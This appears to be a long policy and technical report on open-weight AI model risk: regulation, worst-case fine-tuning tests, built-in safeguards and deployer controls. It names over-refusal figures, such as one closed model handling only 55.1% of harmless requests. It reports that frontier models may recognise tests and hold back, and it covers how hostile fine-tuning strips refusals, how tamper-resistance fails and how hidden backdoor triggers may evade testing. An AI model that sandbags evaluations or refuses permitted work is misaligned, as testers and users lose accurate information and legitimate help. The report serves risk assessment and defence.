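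A better reply is that defences also improve. If hospitals cut the success rate by 3 points between releases, it would end at 15 per cent instead of 42. They might cut it further if the new models were good at finding flaws to fix. Whether hospitals do improve is a factual question, so a company cannot assume that they will. Thinking Machines therefore considers defenders' readiness when deciding whether to release a model, but does not yet know how to measure it.

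Companies could also keep the baseline fixed. If they agreed never to go more than 20 points above the rate without AI, the fifth model would just pass and the sixth would fail. Meta uses a similar baseline when it chooses which catastrophes to cover. One of its criteria is that people could not already cause the outcome with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so an outcome can still meet this criterion if other companies' models already make it possible. The baseline for Meta's "critical" rating is less fixed, because a model can hardly "uniquely enable" an attack that a rival's model already enables.

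Under a fixed limit, the sixth company would have to withhold a model barely more dangerous than the fifth company's, and this would do little for safety if the other companies ignored the limit. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way for one company to estimate the effect of its own release, but a poor rule for a whole industry. A limit on total risk would work only if most developers followed it, which would probably require a law or an agreement between governments.

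### Legal duties in the European Union and California

The European Union and California both regulate how large developers manage catastrophic risks. Neither bans developers from publishing the weights of powerful models or sets a shared limit on the total risk from those models.

#### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of the documentation, but Kitson notes that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

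The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers often estimate the number of calculations by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step and the number of pieces of text it trains on. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at each step, so it would exceed the threshold after about 40 trillion pieces of text. Meta does not state in its announcement how much training the model received.

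Kitson presents the release of Muse Spark Open as consistent with the open-source exemption. Meta probably cannot use the exemption for this model, even if it falls below the systemic-risk threshold, because its licence restricts commercial use. The exemption is more likely to cover Muse Glimmer, because Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that how Meta files in Europe would depend on whether it published Muse Wonder's weights. If the model has systemic risk, the safety duties would be the same either way.

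The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to assign responsibility for severe risks and give the people responsible enough resources. Mistral signed, but Meta refused and has to show compliance in other ways. The European Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

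#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the internal governance that puts the rules into practice. The law does not require a named safety officer or give safety staff a veto.

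The law has no exemption for open weights. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases a new model above the threshold, and the summary can go in the model card. If Muse Spark Open is above the threshold, its model card could satisfy the law before the full evaluation report appears. A start-up with lower revenue has to publish some basic information about a model above the threshold but does not need a framework.

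Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. The European Commission can go further and order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

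## Testing what a model can do once its safeguards are gone

Frontier safety frameworks set limits based on what a model can do, but tests of the finished model often measure what it is willing to do. An open-weight model can be capable of much more than it is willing to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. OpenAI's staff asked the model long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20 per cent. The version they meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After they removed its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

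*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of potential attacker: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. Once a professional team has published an altered copy of a model, ordinary users can download it. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, CTC at West Point, a research centre at the American military academy, published pilot results from a counter-terrorism test in which altered models had almost no guardrails left.

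### The steps of a worst-case fine-tuning test

Before releasing a model, a developer can run a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which staff decide what kind of attacker to imitate and train the model as that attacker might. They then compare the result with other models and judge how much danger the release would add.

The kind of attacker a test assumes can determine its result. In the master's thesis *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) complains that developers often leave this assumption unstated. Zhang proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. They should do so before the test, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, so that nobody can pick a weaker attacker after seeing the scores.

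Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, a small open-weight model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta left this out because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But a non-expert can download a copy that an expert has altered, so the assumption does not justify leaving out the test.

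Once staff have decided what kind of attacker to imitate, they train the model to comply with harmful requests, which reveals abilities it already has. They may also train it in the dangerous subject, which can add new ones. They then give the altered model the same tests as existing closed and open models and, if possible, human experts. Staff compare its results with those of a closed model the company has already rated to see how near it is to a threshold, and with those of open models to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing it would add.

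The invented scores below show how the comparison works and how it can mislead.

| Model | Score on a test of dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|
| New model as shipped | 0 |
| New model without refusals | 30 |
| New model after further training in the subject | 36 |
| Best existing open-weight model without refusals | 33 |
| Best existing open-weight model after further training | 39 |

Refusals hid 30 points of ability in the new model, and further training added 6. If the developer alters only its own model, it will compare the new model's 36 with the older model's 33 and conclude that the release gives criminals 3 extra points. But criminals could also train the older model and reach 39, so the release would add nothing on this test. A developer that trains only its own model will therefore tend to overstate the marginal risk.

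### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The practice began with OpenAI's study. Its researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, and who could collect specialist data. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training. To imitate the attacker, the researchers applied OpenAI's best training methods to a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model. They did not release the altered versions.

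They wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model to the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

#### Biology

The researchers removed nearly all of the model's refusals and trained it on biology tasks with a web browser. They compared the modified model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

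| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long questions on creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

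The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this task. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might give people slightly more biological capability than the models they could already download. They had not fine-tuned the Chinese models used for comparison, so the real increase was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

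#### Cybersecurity

For the cyber test, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges from hacking competitions and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. After training, the model's score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would risk being noticed on a live network.

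According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High capability in either subject.

#### The outside review

OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method before it released the model. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one only partly done. Among the more substantial changes, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overstated the models' performance and added training material closer to that test.

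METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and OpenAI did not ask it whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its public account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR writes that its conclusions did not change.

The most important disagreement was about the threshold for High, for which METR wanted clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" based on test results, threat models and safeguards. It later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore know that the altered model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how much higher it would have had to score to change OpenAI's decision.

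### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 and those of Inkling-Small on 30 July, after testing each in three ways.

Thinking Machines reports that Inkling and Inkling-Small did about as well as other open-weight models on three sets of internal tests, which covered weapons and cyberattacks, other misuse, and harmful requests in several media. The table gives some of the scores for safe behaviour from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). FORTRESS contains both harmful and harmless requests. A high score on the harmful requests means that the model handles them safely, while a low score on the harmless ones indicates over-refusal.

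| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Inkling does well here for an open-weight model. But these scores are for the model as shipped, so we can learn little from them about a copy without refusals.

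Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research also tested the models as outside evaluators. Some of their tests were long, open-ended conversations, because a model may start to encourage a user's delusions only after many exchanges. The company reports that after all this testing Inkling still sometimes complied with harmful requests when the user presented them as role-play or asked indirectly, and it recommends that deployers add a guard model. The company also found Inkling well below the most capable public models on loss of control.

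For the fine-tuning study, the staff tested what the model card calls "refusal-suppressed variants" on weapons and cyberattacks. The name suggests that they mainly removed the model's refusals and, unlike OpenAI, did not also train it in the dangerous subjects. If so, they measured the ability Inkling already had, which a determined attacker might increase with further training.

Thinking Machines did not publish the altered models' scores, so readers cannot interpret the results for themselves, as they can with OpenAI's study. They have to trust the company's statement that the altered versions of Inkling were no more dangerous than the models already available. FAR.AI's outside testing offers some reassurance because it covered the same subjects, but Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI had access to the altered versions.

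### Which developers have published such tests

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only OpenAI had reported tests of an altered model. They note that other companies may have run such tests without reporting them.

| Developer | Model | What it has published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | A full study with scores |
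| Thinking Machines | Inkling and Inkling-Small | An outline and a conclusion, without scores for the altered versions |
| Meta | Code World Model | Its reason for omitting the test |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | A promise of a full evaluation report |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, LG, Microsoft and Nvidia | Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Granite 3.3, EXAONE Deep, Phi-4 and Nemotron Nano | No mention of such a test |
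| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.3 | No mention of such a test |

Meta has changed its position on testing models after malicious fine-tuning. In the Code World Model report, dated May 2026, Meta acknowledges that a fuller assessment would include such fine-tuning and says it will explore this for later open models. Meta may have done the testing for that report much earlier, since all the comparison models date from 2025. The framework Meta published in April 2026 already requires a worst-case fine-tuning test before any weights become public. The full report on Muse Spark Open should show whether Meta met this requirement.

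In November 2026, three Z.ai employees and five people at Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 about three months earlier, with a model card that contains no such results. The framework cites that release as a good example of staged access, and Z.ai's security partners may also have tested altered versions of the model. Z.ai's next major release will give better evidence of whether the company follows the framework's advice.

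Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version. This measures the effect of the filtering, but not what an attacker could get the finished model to do by training it further.

### What the tests can miss

#### Attackers get better after the release

A company runs its test once, but the weights may circulate for years, and in that time attackers may get better training methods, cheaper computing, and harnesses that let the same model do more. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harness was simple, that their specialist training data was limited, and that an attacker could give gpt-oss more general training on the biological texts OpenAI had left out.

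Someone might also retrain the model without meaning any harm. METR's example is a biology start-up that does so extensively for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up could have more money and better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but OpenAI had excluded such cases from the review.

OpenAI's main defence is that it used some of the best training methods in the industry, which few attackers could match at the time. This argument is good for the first months after a release but weakens later. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer materially changes the training data, training methods, tools or form of release. Retesting would help with the next version of a model, but not with copies people have already downloaded.

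#### A test may not draw out the ability

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes Krueger, adds that in the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state with weapons of mass destruction.

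Testers cannot try every attack, because they can vary the data, the length of training and many other settings. A safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Casper and colleagues found that research had concentrated on fine-tuning and neglected other ways of altering a model. OpenAI tried several additional methods in its cyber test, and none raised the score by more than four percentage points. That makes a large hidden ability less likely, though all the methods came from OpenAI.

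Testers can also miss an ability by chance if they make too few attempts. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, a tester who made only three attempts would have missed this ability 73 per cent of the time. The two institutes do not describe any fine-tuning of the model. UK AISI acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that its method probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute did not try to optimise their performance.

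Developers mostly test models on harmless substitutes for weapons work, such as finding the error in a laboratory procedure. A good score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a more realistic study, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans with a model's help and 67 experts judged the plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could not know which would have worked.

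#### The model may recognise the test

Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test could appear less capable than it is. After release, it could then give users help that it did not give during testing.

Worst-case fine-tuning should make a model less likely to hold back in tests if the training rewards it for doing well at the dangerous task, since holding back would keep losing it reward. Removing only the refusals probably gives less protection, because a model can answer every question and still answer badly. Wallace and colleagues do not list this problem among their study's limitations. Thinking Machines had Apollo look for signs that Inkling detected it was being tested, but gives no figure in the model card for how often Inkling showed them.

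Thinking Machines calls safety testing an "imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model can do in the real world. That seems a fair reply to critics who would abandon the tests, but it doesn't settle how much to trust a reassuring result. Tse and colleagues want developers to assign wider uncertainty to risk estimates for open-weight models and to report that uncertainty. A statement that a model "did not reach High" leaves out how close it came and how confident the testers were.

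### What a test costs

Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines has published what its fine-tuning study cost, but a rough estimate is possible.

OpenAI's paper has five authors, who thank more than twenty colleagues. If five researchers each worked for two months at a salary of $370,000 a year, their pay would total about $310,000. That salary is the midpoint of the range in OpenAI's recent advertisements for safety jobs.

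**Computing.** Inkling needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips to run at full precision, and training usually needs more. If a company used 128 chips for three weeks at $3 per chip-hour, it would spend about $190,000. To match the attacker OpenAI imagined, it would have to spend between $1 million and $10 million. Running the tests afterwards costs much less. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so ten would cost $460.

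OpenAI recruited 12 outside biologists with doctorates to set the human standard for one of its tests. SecureBio had eight days to examine the closed model GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In addition to the automated tests, three experts spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. A study with hundreds of participants takes far more work. If each of the 527 participants and 67 experts in the attack-planning study gave only one day, that would add up to more than two years of full-time work for one person.

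On these assumptions, a basic fine-tuning test costs about half a million dollars, excluding outside experts' fees, and a test that matches the attacker OpenAI simulated costs from $1.3 million to a little over $10 million. The computing budget affects the estimate most. According to Casper and colleagues, a simple alteration of a small model can cost an attacker tens of dollars. A company with little money can therefore still run a useful test, but it cannot claim to have found the worst case.

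Companies may find it harder to make time for this testing than to pay for it. METR's 14 working days covered only the changes OpenAI made after the review, when OpenAI already had a method and first results. A test on that scale would hardly fit into the 11 days Moonshot planned between launching Kimi K3 and releasing its weights. Tse and colleagues consider a simplified evaluation enough for models far behind the best closed ones. They reserve the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that surpass the best closed models.

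## Safeguards in the model and safeguards left to its users

A developer that publishes a model can build safeguards into the weights, so every copy starts with them, or give deployers tools and advice for protecting their own copies. An attacker can remove the built-in safeguards with further training and ignore the tools and advice. But most people who run open-weight models are not attackers, and both kinds of safeguard can work well for them.

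### Safeguards that travel with the weights

#### Refusal training

To teach a model to refuse, staff collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and train the model on these pairs. They add similar-looking harmless requests with helpful answers to make the model less likely to refuse them. They can also give the model two answers to the same request and train it to prefer the better one.

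Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but removes little of the knowledge itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Each step of training adjusts the model's weights slightly after it processes a batch of text. According to the paper, refusal training and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. In the paper's own attacks, each step used about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so fifty steps would take 1.5 million tokens, about as much text as ten long novels.

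#### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also leave dangerous texts out of the training data so that the model never learns what is in them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on biology by training several versions of a small, 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on filtered data. They then tried to teach the filtered versions the material they had left out.

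The researchers' filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for words from a list that another AI model compiled from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training data, as about 92 per cent did for the main training run. A small AI classifier then checks the rest and selects which to remove. A manual on hospital hygiene might fail the first stage because it mentions pathogens often, but the classifier should classify it as harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged.

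The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. It took 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a day and a half, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per chip-hour.

Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects without lowering their scores on unrelated tests. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training methods in the study withstood. That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training text. An attacker who could collect enough specialist text could still retrain a model for far less than it would cost to build one.

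Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. The filtered models could still use dangerous material when the researchers gave it to them, as a search tool might. This weakness probably matters more now than in 2025, because agents routinely search the web. The models in the study were also small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version got half the questions right on a four-choice biology test. A much stronger model might use the harmless science that remained to work out some of what the filter removed.

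Moonshot's later attempt to filter out cyber material had less effect, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still very good at hacking. Hacking may be harder to filter out than dangerous biology. It draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep, whereas few customers need a model that knows how to make a virus more contagious. Those who do, such as vaccine researchers, are worse off when a developer filters this knowledge out.

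A developer has to decide before the main training run whether to filter the training data. If staff discover a dangerous ability a week before release, filtering the data would mean training the model again from the start.

#### Training meant to resist tampering

Researchers have also looked for ways to make post-training harder to undo. One method, circuit breaking, changes the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Researchers train the model so that harmless requests produce the same activations as before, while harmful ones produce activations unrelated to the originals. This is meant to disrupt how the model processes harmful requests, rather than just training it to refuse them. In latent adversarial training, researchers alter the activations to push the model towards bad behaviour, and train it to behave well anyway.

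These methods help against some jailbreaks but have not solved the problem of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone existing tamper-resistant training within several hundred steps. They left out one well-known method, TAR, partly because earlier tests found that it damaged the model's fluency and still failed to resist fine-tuning.

| Safeguard | When the developer adds it | How much hostile training it withstands | What it leaves open |
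|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After the main training run | Usually a few dozen steps | The model keeps the knowledge |
| Circuit breaking and similar methods | After the main training run | Several hundred steps at most | Further training can bring the knowledge back |
| Data filtering | Before the main training run | Up to 10,000 steps in the 2025 study | The model can use dangerous material that someone supplies |

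Circuit breaking partly makes up for the weakness of data filtering, because it can stop a model from using dangerous material that a user supplies. A developer therefore has good reason to use both. But none of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information. A developer that relies on them still needs a worst-case fine-tuning test to find out how much protection is left.

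### Scale AI's training of Nemotron

Safeguards that a determined attacker can remove may still be valuable to an organisation that wants to keep them. On 1 December 2026 Scale AI, which sells training data and AI services, published results from extra post-training of Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models. Its *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses a model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst asks for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks, supposedly for a training exercise, how to cause one. No outside filter checks these requests, so the model has to answer the first and decline the second.

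| Test | Model | Before | After | Effect on legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk score on FORTRESS (lower is better) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 | Over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 12.5% |
| Requests to profile people that the model declined | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 8% | 59% | The model completed 99.8% of lawful versions |
| Planted instructions to waste tokens that the model ignored | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 47% | 93% | No loss of ability |

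#### Dangerous requests

Thinking Machines also tested Inkling on FORTRESS, Scale AI's own benchmark. Scale AI wrote 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones for it, covering weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities.

The company trained Lightning in stages. First it fine-tuned the model on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts written by its red team, which cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Later stages cut the score to 15.3 but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 4.5 percentage points, or about 22 of the 500 tested. That trade-off may suit the defence agency, but a chemistry teacher who often asks about explosive reactions might prefer the version after the first stage.

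These results are for Lightning with "thinking" switched on, meaning the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Deployers often switch thinking off to save time and money, but doing so lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1 (higher is safer), a larger drop than the gain from Scale's training.

#### Profiling

To test for profiling, Scale wrote 260 requests to score or sort people by traits the model has to guess, such as religion or national origin. It paired each request with a lawful version that leaves out the profiling. For example, a company may ask a model to rank job candidates by interview score, but not to flag those who are probably foreign-born.

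Scale used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The share of profiling requests that Bolt declined rose from 8 to 59 per cent. Bolt also declined 54 per cent of requests in two areas outside the training data, one of them tenant screening, so it had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But it still complied with roughly 107 of the 260 profiling requests, too many for a bank that uses it for lending to ignore.

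The training used the equivalent of 27 hours on a single GPU, and the computing cost about $186. Paying the people who wrote the test and designed the rewards presumably cost far more, though a second company could reuse their work cheaply.

#### What the results are worth

Scale AI sells this kind of training and, in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), published the same day, invites businesses and government agencies to buy it for their own models. Scale also wrote the tests and much of the training material, so the material may resemble the tests more than it resembles what real users ask. The improvements are large enough that some would probably show up in an independent test, but a buyer should run one before relying on the exact figures.

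The scores also do not measure how much of the improvement would survive if an attacker retrained the models. Since Scale used ordinary post-training methods, there is little reason to expect the improvement to last much longer than other refusal training. This matters a great deal for copies held by criminals but hardly at all for the defence agency, whose analyst can send requests to the model but presumably cannot alter it.

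### Tools and advice for deployers

#### Guard models and monitors

Deployers can use OpenAI's and Alibaba's guard models for free. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is meant to catch both attempts to bypass content rules and instructions that an attacker has hidden in other material. A deployer can update a guard model in an afternoon without retraining the main model.

The deployer also has to decide which text the guard checks. Ubicloud, a hosting company that tested three open-weight models, found that a model's visible answer could be harmless while its written-out reasoning contained a secret or other forbidden content. A guard that checks only the answer would miss this. If the deployer stores the reasoning in a log that many employees can open, the secret has leaked even if no user saw it in an answer. Ubicloud has a commercial interest in the subject, but deployers can easily check the finding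 on their own systems.

Defenders who have a model's weights can monitor its internal activations, which customers of a closed service normally cannot do. According to 凤凰网's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news article, the American company Goodfire is working with Nvidia on a monitor that checks a model's activations for signs of harmful intent. Such a monitor might detect a problem before the model produces any text.

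#### Controls on agents

An agent can do damage without saying anything forbidden, for example by deleting the wrong files. Runtime controls limit what it can do while it works. *NVIDIA and over 100 partners launch open AI agent safety platform* (Daws, 2026) describes Nvidia's September release as a combination of sandboxing and monitoring built into the hardware. ABC News linked the release to security incidents that AI companies had disclosed in the months before it.

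These controls have a big advantage over refusals because they do not depend on what the model has learned. If the harness gives an agent no way to send email, no jailbreak or fine-tuning will make the agent send any. The protection lasts as long as the deployer keeps the permissions tight. This takes some discipline because employees tend to ask for more access.

#### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it often does more to protect the developer than the deployer. Meta provides Muse Glimmer without any warranty under the Apache 2.0 licence. A company that loses money because of a mistake by the model would normally have no claim against Meta under the licence.

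#### The Microsoft and Nvidia guidance

In October 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, a guide for organisations that run such models. Scovetta introduced it on Microsoft's security blog as a shared classification of risks with matching tests and controls (*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, 2026). The classification covers cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the ways people and AI affect each other, according to a Swedish news article (Techkoll, *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker*, 2026).

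Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that the guidance advises organisations to check where a model came from before they test it, and to add their own safety controls. Checking the origin first makes sense because anyone can alter a model and upload it under a familiar name, and a hidden change might appear only in response to a phrase that no tester would think to try.

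Nvidia signs its model files so that deployers can more easily check whether they have been altered. It publishes a hash for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and puts a digital signature on the whole set. A deployer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the published ones, which will no longer match if even one weight has changed. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones Nvidia published, but not that the model behaves well. The signature also stops matching once a deployer fine-tunes the model, so the deployer should sign its own version.

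#### Model Risk Bench

On 1 December Nvidia followed the guidance with Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and tools it built on its joint work with Microsoft. The code is public. Techkoll reports that a company called Alice contributed seven sets of test data based on real attacks, and that Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, contributed a dozen tests. According to 凤凰网, Cisco supplied models and tools for tasks such as protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from.

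The same article describes how a deployer would use the suite. The deployer would test several models, choose one, use post-training to correct the weaknesses found, and then repeat the tests to see whether the correction worked. This last step is easy to skip but important, because training that fixes one problem can cause another, as the rise in Lightning's over-refusal shows.

Nvidia publishes its own models, so it has an interest in which risks the suite measures and how. It helps that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has applied parts of the classification in a Safety Index that compares open and closed models on the same tests. The index begins with cybersecurity and harmful content. Companies can read the results, while the developers get private reports. Developers may train their models on the tests in any public suite, and deployers would then see scores that overstate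 how safe the models are in use.

### One hospital and its model

A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' records and draft letters to their family doctors might choose an open-weight model so that the records can stay on its own computers. In *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley considers this a principal advantage of such models, but warns that the organisation that installs the system becomes responsible for securing and running it. The table shows roughly how the work would differ if the hospital bought a closed service instead.

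| Task | Closed service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the model files are genuine | Developer | Hospital |
| Secure the servers that run the model | Developer | Hospital |
| Filter harmful requests and answers | Mostly the developer | Hospital |
| Watch for misuse | Developer and hospital | Hospital |
| Limit which records the model can reach | Hospital | Hospital |
| Test the model on the hospital's own kind of letters | Hospital | Hospital |
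| Comply with privacy law | Hospital, with duties for the developer as its contractor | Hospital |
| Correct a flaw in the model | Developer | Hospital, which can install a new version if the developer publishes one |

Some of these tasks are ordinary computer administration. If the hospital already runs its own record system, it knows how to secure a server and control who logs in. It can also limit the model's access to the record of the patient whose letter it is writing, so that a mistake cannot expose other patients' records.

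Testing the model is less familiar work. According to NVIDIA's *Can You Audit an AI Model for Security Vulnerabilities?*, an audit should cover the model, its training data where available, the prompts, the documents it retrieves, the guardrails and its behaviour under attack. NVIDIA's free tool garak can automate some of these checks. But an automated tool can't recognise a dangerous mistake in a letter about a heart patient on its own, so a doctor or pharmacist has to help write the tests.

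For example, hospital staff might remove a patient's weight from a record and ask the model for a dose that depends on it. The safe response is to point out that the weight is missing. In Scale's tests of overreliance, meaning too much trust in a model's answers, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86 per cent of the time with thinking on and 37 per cent with thinking off. If the hospital saw similar rates in 100 such cases, switching thinking off would raise the number of cases in which the model missed the gap from 14 to 63. No developer could decide for the hospital whether to switch thinking off, because the decision depends on whether a pharmacist checks every dose afterwards.

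The guard model also needs local settings. A general-purpose filter might block questions about overdoses, which doctors in an emergency department have to ask. The hospital would have to loosen that rule for its doctors and perhaps keep it for a chatbot that patients use. The hospital also has to keep logs to detect misuse, and it must protect the medical information they contain.

A large teaching hospital may have staff who can do all this, but a rural hospital with two computer technicians probably does not, even though running the model safely is no easier there.

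### When someone finds a flaw after release

Suppose that in March, three months after the hospital installed the model, a researcher discovers that certain formatting in a referral letter makes the model mix up two patients. The researcher tells the developer, which trains a corrected version and publishes it in April. With a closed model, every customer would get the correction the same day.

What happens to existing copies depends on who runs them. A hosting company can switch to the new version and protect all its customers at once, although customers whose software relied on the old model's behaviour may object. Our hospital has to download the new weights, check the signature and repeat its tests. If it had fine-tuned the old version on its own letters, it also has to fine-tune the new one, because its altered weights don't contain the developer's correction.

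A nearby clinic may be worse off. It uses a derivative that a stranger fine-tuned, uploaded under another name and no longer updates. The clinic's staff may not know which model theirs came from, so they could read about the flaw in the news without realising that it affects them.

#### Who tells the people with copies

In most cases, nobody has a list of who holds copies of an open-weight model. The developer can put a warning in the model card and on the download page, but a hospital that downloaded the model in December has no particular reason to visit that page in April. If a developer asked people to register before downloading, it would have addresses for the first holders, but not for anyone who got a copy from them.

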